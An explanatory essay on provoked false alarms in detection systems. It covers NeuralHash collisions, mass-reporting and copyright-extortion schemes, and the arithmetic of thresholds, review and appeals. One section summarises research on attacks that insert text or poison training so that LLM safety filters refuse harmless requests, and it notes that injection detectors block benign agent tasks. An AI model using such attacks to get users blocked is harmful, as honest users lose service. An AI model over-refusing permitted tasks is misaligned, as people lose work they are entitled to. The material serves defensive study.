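Apple (2021) planned to use a perceptual hash called NeuralHash to check photos for known child abuse images as customers uploaded them to iCloud. When Apple compared 100 million harmless photos with a database of abuse images, it found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher, and planned to examine an account only after about 30 matches. At the assumed rate, someone with 100,000 photos should expect 0.1 false matches, so getting 30 by accident would be practically impossible.

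This calculation assumes that false matches happen independently and by chance. An attacker who got 30 specially altered pictures into someone's library could reach the limit no matter how rare accidental matches were.

NeuralHash was already on Apple's devices. According to Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted it, and Cory Cornelius used that work to make a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) reports that within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous people had made several images that matched a chosen target, which is normally harder than making any two images match. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) showed that collisions were possible with only minor visible changes. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for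 Physical Surveillance* (2022) notes that researchers have also demonstrated targeted collisions for Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ.

Apple had planned for altered pictures. Once an account passed the limit, Apple's servers would check a low-resolution version of each matching picture with a second, independent hash. Employees would then look at any pictures that still matched before closing the account or reporting anyone. Educated Guesswork points out that the second hash must also be secret, because otherwise an attacker might make a picture that matches both. Apple planned to keep the second hash on its servers and could replace it if it leaked.

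An outside test suggests that a second check can work. 9to5Mac reports that Brad Dwyer of the company Roboflow ran the published pair of images through CLIP, an OpenAI image model, which easily told them apart. But the test covered only one pair, whose maker had presumably not tried to fool CLIP.

Human review should also work better here than it did for the fathers whom Google reported, because a reviewer looking at an altered picture of a dog would still see a dog. But nobody knows how well these checks would have withstood a determined attacker, because Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security.

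More recently, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for collisions between unaltered pictures. In theory, it should take about 280 trillion attempts to find one by brute force in a hash as long as NeuralHash's. Using photos of faces, they found several NeuralHash collisions after about 65,000 attempts, and Apple reproduced all of their results. They also found near-matches in PhotoDNA after roughly 25,000 to 130,000 attempts, depending on how close a match had to be.

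They also object that PhotoDNA's co-creator never explained how he arrived at his figure of 1 false match in 50 billion, so accidental matches could be much more common. The experiment doesn't provide a better estimate, because it used celebrity faces and ordinary pictures, not a real list of abuse images. But it does show that checking an image with a second hash adds less protection if both hashes make mistakes on faces than it would if their errors were unrelated.

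### Complaints as a weapon

Users can also provoke a false match by complaining. Meta defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of its reporting tools to get accounts or posts wrongly taken down. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints about people who had criticised the government. The network relied mainly on real and duplicate accounts, so removing obviously fake ones would not have stopped it. *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (JURIST, 2023) reports that a network linked to Bolivia's government used mass reporting against opposition figures.

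Others provoke false alarms for money. ProPublica found a man who wrote that he had made about $300,000 "just off banning and unbanning pages". *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (Bradbury, 2026) summarises a BBC investigation into a similar business, in which criminals file false copyright complaints until Instagram suspends an account, then demand a ransom to withdraw them. The owner of a history account paid $50 in cryptocurrency because he expected Meta to take weeks to help, and the scammers immediately targeted him again.

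SFLC.in's *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026) describes the same scheme in India, where several creators have petitioned the Delhi High Court. Bradbury reports that in one Indian case, Meta acknowledged that 13 copyright notices against one user were fraudulent and restored the account.

Some customers pay far more than $50 to silence someone. In the summer of 2026, YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, over copyright complaints about three videos. One showed luxury handbags belonging to a politician's wife. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) reports that a Monitori reporter, posing as a customer, wrote to one of the complainants, who said his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000. When she revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 a video. YouTube restored the channel. Facebook took down Monitori's page a few days after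 YouTube removed the channel, and restored it when the outlet objected.

An attacker may be able to get an account suspended without even filing a complaint. In Serbia, students, journalists and activists suddenly gained large numbers of suspicious Instagram followers between November 2025 and January 2026, and Instagram suspended many of their accounts. In *Instagram Sabotage* (2026), SHARE Foundation suspects that someone sent the followers to trigger Instagram's automatic rules against inauthentic behaviour. The attacks usually began on a Friday evening, probably to delay a response.

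The explanation is plausible but unproven. Instagram suspended at least one organisation that had no such surge, and at least one outlet had a surge but was not suspended. Most owners eventually reached a human reviewer, who promptly restored the account.

Such attacks are probably uncommon compared with other online abuse. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* estimated that mass reporting likely affected thousands of Europeans but was a smaller problem than insults. The victims are often people whose work attracts enemies. One user interviewed for *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) said hateful groups had got friends and colleagues suspended by falsely reporting them for spam or other offences.

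### Text that makes a filter refuse

Language models' safety filters have a similar weakness. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied how an attacker could get an honest user blocked by adding a short piece of text to everything the user sends. They call this a denial-of-service attack, the usual term for one that makes a service unavailable. The added text could look like meaningless words, so a person might not recognise it as the cause of the blocking.

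They tested it on harmless questions about subjects such as mathematics and programming. The table gives the results for text in one fixed position.

| Filter or model | What the attacker could do | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Inspect the model's parameters | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only send requests | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Only send requests | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Only send requests | 15.5% |

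The third version of Llama Guard, Meta's open filter, was more vulnerable than the first. Zhang and colleagues think developers had given too little attention to provoked false positives. GPT-4o was much less vulnerable, refusing less than 1% of requests when the researchers used text designed to trigger Llama Guard 3. They attribute this to GPT-4o's reasoning ability but did not test that explanation. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how current filters would perform.

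An attacker also needs a way to insert the text. In the study's main scenario, the attacker changes a template on the user's computer by exploiting a software flaw or tricking the user into installing a malicious one. Someone with that much access could often do worse, but provoking refusals has the advantage that the user is likely to blame the filter.

Zhang and colleagues also tried corrupting the training of two models. With 20 harmful training examples, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of harmless requests that contained an ordinary-looking phrase, but GPT-4o refused only 13%.

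Existing defences did badly. Zhang and colleagues tested two jailbreak defences on the open models, which reduced the attack's success rate to around 40%. But the defences left the filters hardly worth running, because even without an attack they then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and flagged more than 10% of safe ones. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) has since listed the attack as one of three prominent denial-of-service attacks on language models.

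AI agents may be easier to reach because they read web pages and emails that strangers write. Liu found that some injection detectors stop many of an agent's harmless tasks even when nobody has planted anything.

### How an opponent changes the arithmetic

When someone provokes false alarms on purpose, the false positive rate measured beforehand no longer applies, although Bayes' theorem still holds. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1,000 of which seriously break its rules, and it suspends any account that receives 50 complaints in a day. Then someone starts selling suspensions, and customers choose 900 harmless accounts as targets.

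| Complaints needed | Targets chosen by an opponent | Rule-breakers suspended | Harmless accounts suspended | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 50 | 900 | 600 | 1,000 | 38% |
| 500 | 900 | 200 | 910 | 18% |

The base rate is 1 in 1,000 in every row. Raising the threshold makes precision worse here, though it would normally improve it. The sellers respond by sending more complaints, while most real rule-breakers never attract 500. A thousand coordinated complaints provide little more evidence than one, so counting each one separately overstates it.

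In the second row, the average false positive rate is still about 0.1%, but for the 900 targets it is 100%. No test on past data could have predicted this, because the number of targets depends on what customers will pay, which depends on whether the suspensions work.

The designer can estimate what an attack costs and what the attacker gains. If one Instagram victim in 20 pays a $50 ransom, each attack brings in $2.50 on average. A defence that raised the cost of an attack to $5 would make the scam unprofitable, though it wouldn't stop a customer willing to pay $3,000 to silence a news outlet. Bradbury warns that AI could make it easier to file false complaints in bulk, which would lower the cost of an attack.

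### Wearing down the people who respond

An opponent can also disable an alarm by setting it off until people ignore it or switch it off. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* describes "poison reports", false reports meant to damage a platform's ability to recognise true ones. They do the most damage when they are numerous and varied. Moderators who believe these reports act against innocent people, but they may miss real harm if they stop trusting reports in general.

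The evidence that false alarms have this effect is indirect. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but mostly routine requests, rather than false alarms, had tired them. The volunteers who reviewed suspicious logins were slower when 86% of the alarms were false than when 50% were, but escalated about as many of the real ones. An opponent would have to add about five false alarms for every real one to raise a team's share of false alarms from 50% to 86%. Neither experiment included an opponent, and both were too short to show the effect of months of false alarms.

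Opponents may get longer-lasting results by provoking a change in the rules. Most of the exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced stayed in force for years, so an opponent who caused enough false alarms to prompt an exclusion might be able to exploit it long after the alarms stopped. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's figures don't show how often anyone has deliberately provoked an exclusion.

### Limiting what a stranger can trigger

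These attacks work largely because a signal from an unverified source can trigger drastic action. Almost anyone can file a complaint or follow an account. A platform can limit the effect of such signals, for instance by letting a complaint from an unknown person start a review but not a suspension.

Yahoo Answers had people check users' reports. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that most reports were valid and that reviewers confirmed them within three days, usually within one. People have less reason to send false reports if those reports rarely lead to removals, though the findings don't prove that the checks prevented false reporting.

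Meta handles copyright complaints differently. According to Bradbury, it does not verify that a complaint is authentic or check the sender's identity before acting. After the BBC pointed out specific accounts, Meta restored the affected content and added protections that it did not describe, but it has announced no general change.

Limits on complaints can also do harm, because some complaints are true and urgent. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account that posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review the threats promptly and acted only after she complained to employees she knew. If a platform gives less weight to strangers' reports, it needs another way for people in danger to get help quickly. It could prioritize reports from people who prove their identity, but some victims have good reason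 not to reveal who they are.

Anthropic's auto mode similarly limits the effect of untrusted text on AI agents, since suspicious text triggers only a warning and doesn't stop the task.

### Recording why the system acted

A record of what triggered an action can help a victim show that someone provoked it. YouTube told Monitori which videos had drawn complaints and gave a complainant's email address, which led the reporter to the man selling takedowns. In Serbia, almost none of the suspended users received a clear explanation, and SHARE Foundation still cannot establish how the attacks worked. The owner of the history account received repeated complaints from the same email address, and Meta could have used that pattern to treat new complaints more cautiously.

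Records of this kind are often missing or vague. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or believed the reason was wrong. It wants platforms to tell users which rule they broke, show them their past violations and disclose the role of automation. Germany's digital services regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most commonly about restrictions without a proper explanation, according to Notebookcheck.

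Instagram already shows users some of this information, but creators in a study called its tool "performative transparency", according to LSE's *Instagram’s Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026). A useful record would have to identify the signal that caused the action, but this can expose honest complainants to retaliation. A platform could withhold a complainant's name and still tell the victim that 40 complaints had come from one address.

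## Checking first, acting mildly and putting errors right

A platform that can't tell a genuine complaint from a false one can pass the case on for a closer look before deciding whether to act. Researchers call this the reject option, because the program declines to decide. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for using it.

In the simplest version, any wrong decision costs 1 and passing a case on costs c. If p is the probability of harm, acting costs 1 − p on average and leaving the case alone costs p. Passing it on is cheaper than both when

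c < p < 1 − c

With c at 0.2, the system acts above 80%, does nothing below 20% and passes on everything in between. If c is 0.5 or more, the middle band disappears, because a system that picks the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

As with a single threshold, the program needs only the range that a case's probability falls in, not the exact value (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). But *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each category.

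A middle band also misses some of the cases that most need review. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous inputs, which resemble both categories, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. A classifier can give a novel input a very confident score, so the system needs a separate measure of how far an input is from the training examples to catch these cases.

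### When a check is worth its price

Real checks take time and sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose a bank suspects that a thief has taken over an account. If freezing an honest customer's account does $500 of harm and leaving a thief in control does $2,000, then without a check the bank should freeze the account when the chance of a thief is above 20%.

The bank could phone the customer first. The call costs $10, and a thief takes $200 while the bank is making it. The call exposes 90% of thieves, but 5% of honest customers fail the security questions and lose access. The expected loss is 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $2,000, or $380, for a thief and 0.05 × $500, or $25, for an honest customer. The expected cost of calling, in dollars, is therefore 10 + 380p + 25(1 − p).

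| Chance of a thief | Do nothing | Freeze the account | Call first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | $495 | $39 |
| 20% | $400 | $400 | $106 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $250 | $213 |
| 80% | $1,600 | $100 | $319 |

Calling is cheapest between about 2% and 54%. It saves the most at 20%, where the bank's other two options cost the same. The doctors Pauker and Kassirer derived two such limits for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

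Delay can matter more than the price of the call. If a thief could take $1,500 during the call instead of $200, the range would shrink to between 7% and 23%.

Treating the check as a simple pass or fail can make it look less useful than it is. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that doctors who treat a graded test this way will test too little, because the best cut-off for the result depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. The bank could likewise demand more convincing answers from a customer it already has strong reason to suspect.

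### A second test that makes the same mistakes

In the first confusion matrix example, the bank declined 29 payments, of which 9 were thefts and 20 were genuine. Suppose it runs a second classifier on those 29, which again catches 90% of thefts and wrongly flags 2% of genuine payments. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the second will probably clear all 20 genuine payments, and precision rises from 31% to about 95%. But if the second wrongly flags half of the genuine payments for the same reasons as the first, about 8 thefts and 10 genuine payments remain declined, and precision is only 45%. In both cases, the bank lets through about one theft that the first classifier had caught.

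Different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had built them.

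In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested pairs of models in sequence. A cheap classifier graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts, and passed the cases it was unsure about to a language model. The language models repeated 96% of the most confident mistakes made by a classifier called Jev, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors had been independent. Some of these shared "errors" may come from grading conventions the models were never told about. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the best sequence was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Using the models in sequence did save a lot of money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the classifiers.

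A different model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 43% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 57%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from that model being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models.

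Adding more checks of the same kind soon stops helping. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models wrong answers that have to get past several checks, and the same mathematics applies to harmless cases that several checks must all flag before a system acts. Suppose half of all cases are harmful, and each check flags every harmful case and 30% of the harmless ones. If the checks' errors were independent, 0.24% of the cases flagged by five checks would be harmless. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times higher. Each check clears the harmless cases that are easy to recognise, so the ones that remain are more likely to be flagged again. If every check of that kind flags certain harmless cases, adding more checks will not clear them.

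Han recommends changing the type of model, the kind of data or the source of evidence. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that changing the model is the least reliable of these. A phone call to the customer gives the bank facts that were never in the payment record, which no second classifier reading the same record can do. (Both stages of Anthropic's guard for Claude Code read the same material.)

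### From a warning to a police report

A system can also respond more mildly. The table applies the cost formula to a marketplace that suspects a seller of fraud. All dollar figures are assumptions. Each threshold compares a response with the one in the row above.

| Response | Harm if the seller is honest | Fraud prevented if not | Use when the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the seller | $1 | $100 | 1% |
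| Ask for proof | $5 | $300 | 2% |
| Delay payouts | $20 | $500 | 7% |
| Limit sales | $60 | $650 | 21% |
| Suspend the account | $200 | $850 | 41% |
| Remove it permanently | $1,000 | $950 | 89% |
| Report the seller to the police | $10,000 | $1,450 | 95% |

If the marketplace could only warn sellers or remove them, it would have to accept more fraud or ruin more sellers who had done nothing wrong.

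How severe an action feels at the time is a poor guide to what it will cost. The harm of a false match is roughly

harm per day × days until someone corrects it + whatever nobody can restore

Elliott's bank cut him off from all his money, which is about as severe as a block gets, but he had it back in three hours. The father whom Google reported lost more than a decade of messages and photos for good, though losing an email account sounds milder. A reversible action can also be corrected when new evidence arrives. If a suspended seller sends a genuine invoice tomorrow, the marketplace can restore the account, which it couldn't do after a permanent deletion.

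An action counts as reversible only if someone reverses it. In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, compared child benefit claims with travel records to find parents who had left the country. It stopped payments before making enquiries. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout. HMRC confirmed that 38% of the matches it investigated were ineligible, down from 54% in a pilot. By April 2026, it had confirmed that 59% of the suspended claims, from about 14,000 families, were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

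The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that, after complaints, HMRC agreed to contact parents and give them a month to reply before stopping any money. From the National Audit Office's figures, the average payment works out at about £160 a month per family. If 38% of the 23,794 claimants were ineligible, paying that group for an extra month would have cost about £1.5 million, a small part of the £60 million that HMRC expected to save from these enquiries.

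### Waiting to see whether signals add up

A single weak signal rarely justifies a forceful response, but several in a short time might. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) analyses what a company should do when hackers are so rare that most alarms about its users are false. It proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long the company should wait after an alarm before acting.

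A rule that acts on a user's third alarm ignores how quickly the alarms arrived, which can greatly change the probability that the user is an intruder. In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 users is an intruder, and intruders set off an alarm every 2 hours on average, while honest users set one off every 50 hours. If alarms arrive at random at those rates, a user with three alarms in the first 3 hours has about a 79% probability of being an intruder. For a user with three alarms in 20 hours, the probability is about 0.1%, because an intruder would have set off many more by then.

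The paper derives the best waiting time, but the calculation is hard to use, so it also offers a simpler, short-sighted version. In simulations, the simpler version did better than several policies in common use, including "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of alarms. The simulations don't include attackers who study the policy. A real attacker who learned the waiting time could try to finish before it ended, and someone who wanted to frame an honest user could send several false signals at once.

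### What a human reviewer adds

Reviewers are most useful when they can get information the software didn't have. Suppose 310 of 1,000 flags are correct. A careful reviewer who clears 80% of the false flags, and wrongly clears 10% of the true ones, raises precision from 31% to 67%. A tired reviewer who clears 20% of the false flags and 2% of the true ones raises it only to 36%, though the company can still say that a person checked every case.

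Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over contrary evidence, makes the second result more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. In Michigan, the proposal to make examiners get a manager's approval before overruling MiDAS would have added this kind of effort.

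Automation bias may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and had good reason to hurry. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. But there were few studies, and an expert in an experiment probably has more time per case than a moderator with a queue.

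Too many flags can overwhelm even careful reviewers. Kim, Dán and Zhu (2024) note in *Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning* that security staff often can't tell which alerts to investigate first. If 1,000 flags arrive each day and each takes ten minutes to review, a company needs more than 20 full-time reviewers. With five, it has to cut the time per case to about two minutes or leave most flags unread.

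A company can test its reviewers by planting cases with known answers, as Anthropic did when it inserted dangerous commands into 1,053 testers' sessions. To test for false positives, the planted cases should be harmless. Companies can also have more than one person judge a case independently. When Meta measures its precision, it sometimes has two people label the same removed post and a third settle disagreements. Doing this for every removal would be very expensive, but it might be reasonable before a permanent ban or a report to the police.

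### Notice, reasons and appeals

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users the right to an explanation and an appeal. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user specific reasons and disclose any use of automation. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions are not binding.

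The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers a wider range of systems. Article 22 generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A frozen bank account could easily be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but a deleted comment probably isn't. Adding a human reviewer takes a decision outside the rule only if the reviewer has real influence over it, and the tired reviewer has very little.

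Users often use their right to complain to platforms. The figures below come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026); *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog's tally of platforms' own reports; and the *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent dispute bodies.

| Where the user complained | Cases | Decided against the platform |
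|---|---|---|
| To the platform, since the DSA took effect | 165 million | 30% |
| To the platform, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| To any dispute body, second half of 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| To Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content, April 2025 to March 2026 | About 2,900 | 59% |
| The same, for suspended accounts only | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 85.5% figure is probably misleading. In 72% of its rulings, Appeals Centre Europe never received the content from the platform and decided for the user by default. If those rulings count as losses, platforms lost 88% of the centre's cases, close to the figure for all dispute bodies. A default ruling may not help the user, since the platform can ignore it. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts, and platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. Its decisions took 65 days on average,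 so even a successful appeal can leave a small business without its account for two months.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well the system works. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements of reasons that eight platforms sent to a public EU database for the second half of 2025. All eight platforms had problems with their data, and some submitted information that contradicted their own reports. X typically took a month to submit a statement.

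### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the share of reversed decisions the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate", but that share is a poor substitute for a true error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, so its true error rate is 10%. Suppose also that reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong removals that reach them and 10% of the right ones.

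If appealing is difficult, perhaps 40 of the wronged users and 20 of the others appeal. The platform reverses 38 of 60 decisions, or 63%. If it adds a one-click appeal button, 80 of the wronged users and 300 of the others might appeal. The platform then reverses 102 of 380 decisions, or 27%. The overturn rate has fallen by more than half, even though the error rate hasn't changed and twice as many wronged users have their posts back.

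Meta reports that more than 90% of Facebook's removals are correct, while Appeals Centre Europe overturns 55% of the Facebook removals it reviews. The figures differ because Meta samples from all removals, while the centre sees only those that someone disputed.

Platforms also reverse decisions for reasons other than a mistake. Meta restores some content because circumstances have changed. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of disputed decisions and YouTube reversed 9.6%, but this gap may have more to do with the kind of dispute than with accuracy. A seller can often settle a case by sending a missing document, while a YouTuber has to persuade someone that a video was acceptable. People can also complain under the DSA when a platform leaves up a post they reported, so some reversals correct false negatives.

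Most of these appeals test only whether a platform followed its own rules, so a removal that follows a bad rule counts as correct, as it does in Meta's precision figures. The European Commission says that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms rather than the law.

### When mildness lets harm through

The main objection to these measures is that real wrongdoers benefit from every delay, warning and second chance. Some evidence suggests that platforms already leave too much harmful content up. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 63% of the cases it reviewed about harmful content they had left up, compared with 52% for content they had removed. Campaign groups chose many of the cases behind the 63% figure, so it is weak evidence about harmful posts in general, but the people those posts targeted still had to wait for a decision.

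The objection is strongest when harm is fast and permanent. Malware can encrypt a company's files in minutes, and stolen money may be unrecoverable within an hour. Waiting is safe only if the defender can detect the attack and respond before it does its damage. The objection also holds when a warning lets the wrongdoer destroy evidence or move the money, and when a mild response lets someone keep trying until they succeed. It is weak for child benefit, where each payment is small and a month's delay costs little.

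Even when harm is fast, the objection usually supports a quick temporary block, not a permanent one. In the example of the thief who can steal $1,500 while the bank is on the phone, if the chance of a thief is 20%, calling first costs $340 on average and an ordinary freeze costs $400. Freezing the account only for the length of the call, which does $30 of harm to an honest customer, lowers the average cost to $94. British banks can similarly delay suspicious transfers, and a guard can hold an AI agent's command to delete a file until the user answers.

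Even a short block would be too disruptive for some users, such as a security team responding to an attack. A developer can check these users in advance, as verified access programs for AI models do.

A temporary block on a bank account needs someone to phone the customer and check. If a bank freezes 500 accounts a day but has staff to phone only 100 customers, the queue grows by 400 a day, and a freeze meant to last an hour lasts for weeks. The bank can avoid this by lifting the freeze automatically after a fixed time unless someone has confirmed the suspicion. Some thieves will then get through, but more of the cost of understaffing will fall on the bank, which decides how many people to employ.
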